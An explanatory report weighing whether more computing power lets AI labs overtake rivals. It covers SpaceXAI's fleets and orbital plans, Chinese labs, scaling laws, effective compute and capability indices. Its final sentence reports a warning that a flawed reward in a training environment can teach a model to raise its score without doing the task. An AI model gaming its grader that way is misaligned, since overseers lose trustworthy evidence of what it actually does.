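# Does more computing power let an AI lab overtake its rivals? GPU fleets, planned orbital data centres and the Chinese labs

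## What compute is and what overtaking would mean

AI labs build and run their models on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and comparable specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Compute is the usual word for the computing power these chips supply. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has very large data centres on the ground and plans to add others in orbit, on solar-powered satellites. The leading Chinese labs have much less compute. Some people expect the labs with the most compute to move further ahead of the rest. Others think a lab with better methods and better data can make up for a shortage of chips.

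Eight labs matter most here, five of them American. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta's AI lab makes Muse Spark, and SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, makes Grok. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that have enormous stocks of chips but give the labs only part of them. The three Chinese labs are Moonshot (the Kimi models), DeepSeek (the V and R series) and the large technology company Alibaba (the Qwen models). All three have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though Alibaba has kept some of its larger models for paying users.

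### What a lab does with its chips

A lab's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented. It has four main uses.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which gives it general knowledge and fluency. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as a maths problem or a software fix, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This second stage can produce large gains. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from work done after pretraining.

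Experiments are the research runs that come before a released model, including small-scale trials of new ideas, tests of data mixtures, and training runs for models that are never released. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers or for the lab's own staff.

Only a small share of a lab's compute goes to the final training runs of the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, including roughly $500 million for the final training runs of released models. Press reports collected by Epoch AI add $1.8 billion for inference, which makes the final runs about 7% of the total. By 2025 inference had grown to about half of OpenAI's compute. A lab with twice its rival's fleet may therefore train a model of the same size and use the extra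 compute for research or for serving customers.

### Units, and how to convert them

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Researchers measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though that figure is a rough estimate.

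The common unit for a fleet's rate of work is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. The H100's peak is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half that, 9.89 × 10^14, in the more precise 16-bit format.

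No fleet works at its peak. Chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs, and the share of peak arithmetic that they actually deliver to the model is their utilisation. The total for a run is then:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a lab puts 100,000 H100e on a single pretraining run for 90 days, in 16-bit arithmetic, at 30% utilisation. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so:

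100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilisation, the total doubles to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning gets less computation from the same chips, because the model has to write out many attempts for each adjustment and the chips do that less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the same chips over the same 90 days yield 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, a sixth of the 8-bit pretraining figure.

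Companies often disclose megawatts instead of chip counts, so readers need to know whether a figure refers to IT power or facility power. IT power covers the chips, the servers around them and the network. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. For recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 for the servers, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for the facility. The combined factor is about 2.44, so a 1,000-watt chip needs about 2,440 watts of capacity at the site. Average consumption is 60–80% of capacity.

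The conversion between megawatts and H100e also changes as chips improve. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.74 million H100e. That is roughly 1,900 watts per H100e in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025. The 100,000 H100e in the example would need nearly 200 megawatts at the 2023 rate and about 110 at the 2025 rate.

H100e is also limited as a measure because it counts peak arithmetic but not memory or the speed of the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Two fleets with equal H100e can therefore be suited to different work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

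### The scaling law and effective compute

The case for compute starts from a regularity. As training compute rises, a model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve, which researchers fit on small runs and extend to large ones. In its simplest form this scaling law is:

L = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut that part by about 11%, and another 11% cut would take ten times as much again. More compute therefore reliably lowers the loss, but each further cut takes more of it than the last. Capability, as measured by tests, is different from loss. A common simplification is that capability rises linearly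 with the logarithm of training compute.

The law holds for a fixed recipe, and recipes improve. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes the standard way to account for this. If a new technique lets a lab reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, the lab has in effect a budget four times larger. Effective compute is:

E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, relative to the recipes of some fixed starting date. With E in place of C, the law becomes L = L∞ + k × (C × A)^(−α), and a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and ten times its efficiency ends up at the same loss. Both camps can accept this equation. They disagree about how far A differs between labs, and for how long.

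"Better methods" and "better data" are both counted in A. A better method changes how the model computes or learns. Examples are the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer that language models now use; a better balance between model size and quantity of text; and training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Better data changes only what the model learns from, through stricter filtering of web text, a better mixture, synthetic text written by other models, or new tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency, which would make their usual name, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer.

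Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it counts as data in this division. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, so a high A can partly reflect compute that another lab paid for.

A is harder to handle than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, published estimates mostly follow the field as a whole (Ho's best guess is a gain of around tenfold a year, with a very wide margin), but overtaking depends on the differences between labs. Ho concedes that one of his own papers assumed equal software quality at every lab, which is "clearly false". Second, A may depend on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, compared Transformers with LSTMs and found a 6.3-fold efficiency gain at 10^15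 FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16. A lab with little compute can copy a method like that and still gain less from it than a lab with more.

### Comparing models, and measuring a lag

To say that one lab is ahead of another takes a common scale. Single benchmarks, as the field calls its standard tests, wear out quickly, since after a year or two every leading model scores near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics behind school examinations. Each model gets a capability c, each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and the expected score is

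score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can link two models that never sat the same one. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

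Differences of a point or two mean little because the 90% intervals are often ten points wide and scores shift when Epoch AI adds new results to the fit. In its table ending in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in a later table GPT-5.2 leads by 153.7 to 153.5.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes two indices that are easy to confuse. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's Intelligence Index, which averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. This index is useful for comparing current models, but not for comparing scores across versions. When version 4.0 came out, the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported, even though the models had not changed. The Progress Index is for tracking trends, and it uses the same kind of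 statistics as the ECI to keep one scale over time.

A lag is the number of months between a leader reaching a level and a rival matching it. It is hard to measure because labs release models in jumps, and a follower almost never gets exactly the leader's old score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to estimate it. Comparing the follower with the next leading model above it makes the lag look short, while comparing it with the one below makes the lag look long. The third way is to draw smooth trend lines through both series and measure the distance between them.

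The estimated lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on how it is measured. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months by this measure, and six when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

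The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for the public tests, and notes that closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest models. Both effects would make the index understate the true lag. Differences in measurement probably also explain some of the starker disagreements about China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, while on the ECI Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

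### Three things "overtake" can mean

People who argue about whether compute lets a lab overtake its rivals often have different events in mind.

A lab may reach the top once, with a model that has the highest score on the day of its release. This happens often, and the lead can be short. On Epoch AI's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on 19 February 2026 with a score of 156.6, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later with 157.7. Such changes depend largely on timing, and with margins this small, it is uncertain whether the lead changed at all.

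Staying at the top is harder, because the lab has to remain ahead after its rivals release their next models. OpenAI led on Epoch AI's scores for about seven months in 2025, from o3's release in April to Gemini 3 Pro's in November.

Widening the gap is a stronger claim still, and a large fleet does not automatically widen it. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap between two labs depends on the ratio of their effective compute. A lab that always has ten times its rival's C, with the same A, keeps a constant lead in points, and the lead grows only if the ratio grows. The lead in months also depends on how fast effective compute grows across the field. A tenfold advantage is a twelve-month lead if effective compute rises tenfold a year, and a six-month lead if it rises a hundredfold.

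If a rival stays six months behind for years, that is evidence that the gap isn't widening, but it doesn't suggest that the rival will ever take the lead.

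## The case that the lab with most compute will lead

On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk posted that xAI (now SpaceXAI) would have "more AI compute than everyone else combined" in less than five years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* reports that he had already set a target of 50 million H100 equivalents within five years, and that xAI had about 230,000 GPUs training Grok. Tom's Hardware thought xAI might conceivably become the largest AI company but was unlikely to outgrow Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle combined.

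The claim requires SpaceX to grow much faster than its rivals. In *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe's co-founder John Collison held with Musk, Patel put the world's AI compute at 20–25 gigawatts. SpaceX had about one gigawatt. To pass everyone else combined five years later, SpaceX would have to multiply its capacity each year by 1.8 to 1.9 times the factor by which the others grew. If the others doubled every year, SpaceX would need to grow about 3.7-fold every year.

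On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August 2026, Musk gave figures to compare with this. Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, reports that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute at the end of June and expected more than two by the end of the year. Musk's "tentative target" was 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or about 15 allowing for delays. Reaching 15 would mean growing nearly fivefold a year, well above the necessary pace. But two gigawatts by December 2026 would mean compute was only doubling each year, and power and cooling can be ready long before anyone installs the chips.

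SpaceX first filed its prospectus on 20 May 2026. In the 3 June version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it tells investors that AI leadership will be "defined by the ability to rapidly scale compute capacity". It considers the main limits on AI's growth to be physical: chip manufacturing, data centres and power. It also says it believes its two Colossus sites, in and around Memphis, are the largest training clusters on Earth, a claim about single clusters, not total fleets.

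Musk argued in the February interview that ideas move between companies along with people, so one lab is rarely more than about six months ahead of another. Labs then hit a "hardware wall", he said, and whichever scales its hardware fastest becomes the leader. He thought that would most likely be xAI.

In the formula E = C × A, Musk expects A to even out between labs, which would leave C to decide who leads. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, six months of gains are worth a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so a lab whose methods were six months behind would need more than 3.2 times its rival's training compute to be ahead. If ideas took a full year to spread, it would need more than ten times. The case therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas spread, and it also assumes that rivals can't close the gap by distillation.

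### The argument applied to Chinese labs

SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 within days, and that early assessments placed it level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. Strictly speaking, SemiAnalysis was right, since K3 did not reach the frontier. But the article also reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, conceded that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the missing compute.

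Yicai Global's *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim* reports that Musk predicted in July 2026 that Grok 4.5 would outperform Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that a Moonshot executive replied "Let's wait and see". Yet Musk does not expect compute to keep Chinese labs behind permanently. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, from the same month, he called K3 impressive and saw a "good chance" that Chinese firms would lead at some point. China has far more electricity than the United States, and he expects it to overcome its shortage of advanced chips.

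The same theory, that hardware decides the winner, implies that China should win if it can eventually build more hardware than its rivals. In January, Musk predicted that China would surpass every other country in AI compute, according to investingLive. That forecast and his December 2025 forecast can both come true only if they refer to different times, or if most of SpaceXAI's compute is in orbit and the January forecast covers only compute on the ground. A post from March 2026 suggests that he does treat compute on the ground and in orbit separately. According to NDTV's account of the post and its replies, Google would win in the West, China on Earth and SpaceX in space.

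### Larger runs, and more of them at once

A larger training run with the same recipe gives a lower loss. This puts a lab ahead only if it uses its extra chips for training rather than for serving customers, the lower loss turns into abilities that people want, and its recipe isn't much worse than its rival's.

One large run gives only a temporary lead. Suppose a lab trains with ten times its rival's compute, and the rival's fleet then grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity recently did. The rival can do a run of the same size after about 29 months. If its methods also become ten times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 26-fold a year, and it reaches the same capability in eight or nine months. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep adding chips too.

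A larger fleet can also train several large models at once. In April 2026 SpaceXAI had seven models in training on Colossus 2. If each run took 90 days, a rival that could do only one such run at a time would need 21 months to do all seven. The lab with more chips would find out in three months which design works best, and a failed run would delay it much less.

But the seven runs share one set of chips, so a lab that uses its fleet this way gives up the single larger run. The trade makes sense if small trials can't predict how large runs will turn out. Otherwise, a rival can run the small trials and train only the winner. Musk himself estimates that whatever a lab learns from the parallel runs spreads within about six months, so the lab has to keep finding new things at that rate, which requires keeping the larger fleet.

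### Revenue that buys more chips

In the loop that SpaceX describes to its investors, cheaper tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) let a lab train more often, build larger models and serve more people. Better models then attract more users, and the income can pay for more chips. Unlike a single large training run, this loop could widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, because each round adds to the leader's advantage in compute.

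Moonshot's experience supports part of this case. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A lab can therefore build a model that people want and still have too few chips to sell it to all of them.

SpaceX's accounts show little sign of the loop so far. In the first quarter of 2026 its AI business, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million and made capital investments of $7.7 billion. In the second quarter revenue rose to $2.6 billion, but spending on AI infrastructure rose to nearly $16 billion. SpaceX has to fund the difference from elsewhere, and in June it planned to sell about $75 billion of shares. Some of the money for chips will also come from a rival, Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25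 billion a month to use capacity at the Colossus sites, according to the May filing quoted in Willison (2026).

The loop favours labs with paying customers, which may not be the labs with the most chips. In the February interview, Dwarkesh Patel put annual revenue at about $20 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and $1 billion for xAI. On those figures, the loop would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic most. Musk was unconcerned, saying that a model that could do everything a person does at a computer would give its maker access to trillions of dollars and could create one of the world's most valuable companies "overnight". He may be right, but if a lab can catch up that quickly, an early lead in revenue won't last.

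### Why a late rival can't simply buy in

A lab can't immediately turn money into compute. Musk told his interviewers that gas turbine makers had sold out through 2030, because only three companies cast the blades and vanes. A utility can take a year just to study a large new connection, and a new chip factory needs about five years to reach volume production. In August he said that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027, and its rivals can't have those chips.

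SpaceX argues that it also builds faster. It says it brought the first cluster at Colossus online in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt site. The comparison isn't quite even, because Colossus went into an existing factory and the benchmark is for a new site. In a closer comparison, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI took six months to reach about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity at Colossus II, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach a comparable amount. xAI's approach included renting gas turbines and running them just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it operate them for up to 12 months without a permit.

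A nine-month head start is useful, but on its own it lasts only until rivals get the same capacity. It becomes a lasting advantage only if SpaceX repeats it at each new site and can pay for the chips. When Ontiveros and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had allocated chips to xAI, but xAI still had to raise the money to buy them.

xAI is also an awkward example for the claim that latecomers can't buy in. It was founded in 2023, and by September 2025 it had what Ontiveros and colleagues considered the largest fully operational single cluster, leaving aside Google's practice of training across several sites. The claim holds better for a rival that starts now, if the queues for turbines and chips have grown since then. How long they last depends on the suppliers. Musk expects memory makers and others who have lived through several busts to expand cautiously, which would protect the companies at the front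 of the queue for some years. It would not stop a lab from renting from one of them.

### Export controls

American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese labs, however much they can pay. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". The controls can keep Chinese labs behind only if the labs are also unable to rent chips abroad or get good ones made in China.

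In mid-2026, restrictions had not firmly closed off either foreign GPUs or domestic chipmaking to Chinese companies. Dylan Patel pointed out in July that these companies could easily rent GPUs outside China, which made part of the restrictions pointless. Musk sees lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as the main obstacle to making them in China. The Dutch firm ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines there. In February Musk expected China to make "pretty compelling chips" within three or four years, and in July he said it was closer to solving the lithography problem than most people realise. By his estimate, American labs' advantage in access to chips is temporary. They also share it, so it doesn't give any of them a lead over the others.

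### Chips in place of researchers

Musk expects companies made up entirely of AI and robots to outperform any that still rely on people. If that applied to AI labs, a lab with twice the chips could run twice as many copies of its best model as researchers looking for better methods. More compute would then raise A as well as C, and the lab's lead could keep growing.

For a lab to take the lead by using its compute to run AI researchers, the models must be able to do the work with little supervision. Running more of them must also lead to more discoveries, not just more experiments waiting for the same chips. And the lab's own model has to be good enough, since a large fleet running a weaker model may achieve less than a smaller fleet running a better one.

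The discoveries also have to stay in the lab, which conflicts with Musk's claim that ideas spread in about six months. If machine-made ideas spread that fast too, the leader has each one to itself for about six months. If they don't, because no employee takes them to a rival, the lead could last much longer. But then A no longer evens out between labs, and a smaller lab with a secret of its own could stay ahead of a larger one.

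### Launching past the power limit

All of this assumes that a company can power the chips it has. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that the world would soon produce more chips than it could power, except in China, perhaps before the end of the year, Fortune (2026) reports. He argues that outside China, chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output is nearly flat.

Musk wants to get around the limits on power supply by putting data centres in orbit. By his figures, a solar panel there yields about five times as much power as on the ground, and it needs no batteries because the sun doesn't set. Orbital data centres also don't have to wait for a grid connection. In February he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity annually than the total then installed on Earth. SpaceX is more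 cautious in its prospectus, where it expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028" and intends them for workloads such as inference.

SpaceX's advantage in orbital computing would come from its rockets. It has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so most rivals that wanted to follow would need its help. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* quotes the company telling investors that it may put its own payloads ahead of customers' to reach its orbital compute goals. If power on the ground becomes the limit, control of launches could support a longer lead than anything SpaceX has on the ground, because rivals can't order a comparable rocket fleet the way they can order turbines.

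However, SpaceX calculates that launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would mean lifting a million tonnes a year. Its Starship rocket, which was still in test flights in May 2026, is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so this would take 10,000 launches a year, or more than one an hour. The company has also warned that orbital AI compute "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reports.

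Even cheap launches would remove only one limit. Musk says power is the constraint until a company can get to space, and chips are the constraint after that. That is why SpaceX and Tesla announced Terafab, a chip-making project, in March 2026. Musk admits that he has never built a chip factory, and the partners had not settled any specific projects by June. Without its own chips, SpaceX would have more places to run them but would still be competing with everyone else for Nvidia's output.

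Gil reports in *SoftBank CEO Son Rejects Musk's Orbital Data Center Plan* that Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, thinks the next few years will count for far more than what happens in a decade. If he is right, capacity that arrives in the 2030s may come too late to decide who leads. SpaceX would also have to keep enough of that capacity for Grok. Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk whether the plan was to lend it to other companies, as the big cloud providers (hyperscalers) do, and Musk answered "Hyper-hyper". This suggests that much of it would go to paying customers, possibly including the labs he hopes to beat.

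## The case that better methods and data can make up for less compute

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that support the view that better methods can make up for less compute. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss since 2023, which labs normally keep private. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years, so total training compute was a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss.

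The other was Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

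A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only a small share of a leading fleet. If all of it were 16-bit pretraining at 30% utilisation, about 43,000 H100e could finish it in 90 days. OpenAI had 40 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, as AI makes research more productive. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Anthropic itself has access to many chips, since it rents capacity from SpaceX as well as from cloud companies. Its figures are evidence that a single run can use modest compute, but much weaker evidence that a whole lab can.

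"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. A Claude model that matched it with under 10^26 FLOP would have made up for a ninefold gap in compute. But Fable 5.1, the Claude model that came within two points of it on the ECI, is one of the likely exceptions. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra may also be too high, as outside estimates for Claude were.

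Both men were arguing about regulation. Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. McCandlish wanted to show that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. He conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so that belief is partly a guess.

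### Gains without a better base model

The clearest example is OpenAI's models, whose scores rose with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 although all three have a loss of 0.279.

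The timing of recent progress also fits this case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The reinforcement learning used to train these models also takes compute, but the gains came from a new way of using it. A lab with a larger pretraining run but no such method would have missed them.

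Pretraining has also become more efficient, judging by two Claude models. Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a loss of 0.250. Opus 5.5, from a smaller class of model, had reached a lower loss of 0.243 by September. Anthropic could have achieved this by training the smaller model on more text, which would have taken more compute. Nesov thinks Anthropic had found better methods, and he guesses that 2026's methods are worth about three times the compute.

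OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Steady growth in compute would have slowed the decline as the loss neared its floor, so something else must have changed. The cause could have been methods, data or a jump in the size of training runs, and the loss curve can't distinguish between them. The earlier rate is also a low baseline, because OpenAI spent part of that period building new models on GPT-4o instead of pretraining better ones.

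### Diminishing returns

With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 11%, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. For a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, this part of the loss is only 12% higher than the leader's.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turn this into a formal argument. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is:

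gap = k × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − k × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

The values k = 1070 and α = 0.155 come from published scaling laws, and $1,000 buys a C₀ of about 10^20 FLOP. The gap starts at zero and peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader spends 70 times as much. By year ten the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. Both models are approaching the same floor, so the leader has less and less left to gain. Using an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 delays the peak to about ten years, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the shape of the curve.

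Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. Scores on a knowledge test converged when they compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price range, but the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute. They are also unsure that the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, since a model trained that way is no longer just learning to predict a fixed body of human text.

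*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the conclusion considerably. It proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The ECI doesn't meet that condition if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. In that case, the lead in the example grows by the same number of ECI points every year, even as the two losses converge.

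The measure that matters depends on how the model is used. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. The first checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheaper model will do once success rates approach 100%. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task, so a model with more compute remains better. Chess is now like the first case. A budget phone can beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger engine on a supercomputer.

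In both papers' models, the developer with more compute always stays ahead, even if only slightly, because everyone has the same algorithms. A smaller lab can narrow the gap, but to overtake the leader it needs better algorithms (a higher A).

### How methods spread

Every lab can use a known method at the same time, whereas a chip can do only one lab's work at a time. Labs learn of methods through publications, hiring and open-weight models. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, described Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed only about half the training compute of the standard rule to reach the same loss, and used a version of it for Kimi K2 that July. Jordan, meanwhile, joined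 OpenAI. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see how its makers designed it.

This helps labs with few chips catch up but makes it harder for them to stay ahead. If a small lab publishes a better method, a rival with ten times the chips can use it too, and their ranking again depends on compute. The small lab may keep its advantage if it keeps the method secret, but the largest labs can also keep their methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that private methods and data could slow the followers substantially. In their model, followers still catch up eventually on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress remains shared.

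The case is therefore strongest when a smaller lab uses public methods to get close to its larger rivals and also has something they can't quickly copy. Private data is a good candidate.

### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much data contributes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so a lab could get one without the other.

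The test runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the result may not carry over to runs of that size. Large models can absorb more bad text than small ones, which have little capacity to waste on it. Patel and Han also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which a small-scale test can't show.

Much of the gain in their experiment came from filtering and broader collection. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Any lab can download these collections, so a lab gains an edge only if it filters text better than their makers did.

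Labs can also generate training data. Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small coding model from 2023, on filtered code and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, an open model 12 times its size. The researchers needed much less compute, but they relied on a model that OpenAI had already paid to train. Generating synthetic text for a frontier model also takes a lot of inference, which favours labs with spare chips.

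Tasks for reinforcement learning may be the most valuable kind of data now, and labs can buy them from specialist firms or build their own. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Quality matters as much as quantity, so a lab that writes better tasks and graders gets more from the same chips. Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan has warned that a flaw in how even one of them rewards a model can teach it to raise its score without doing the task.

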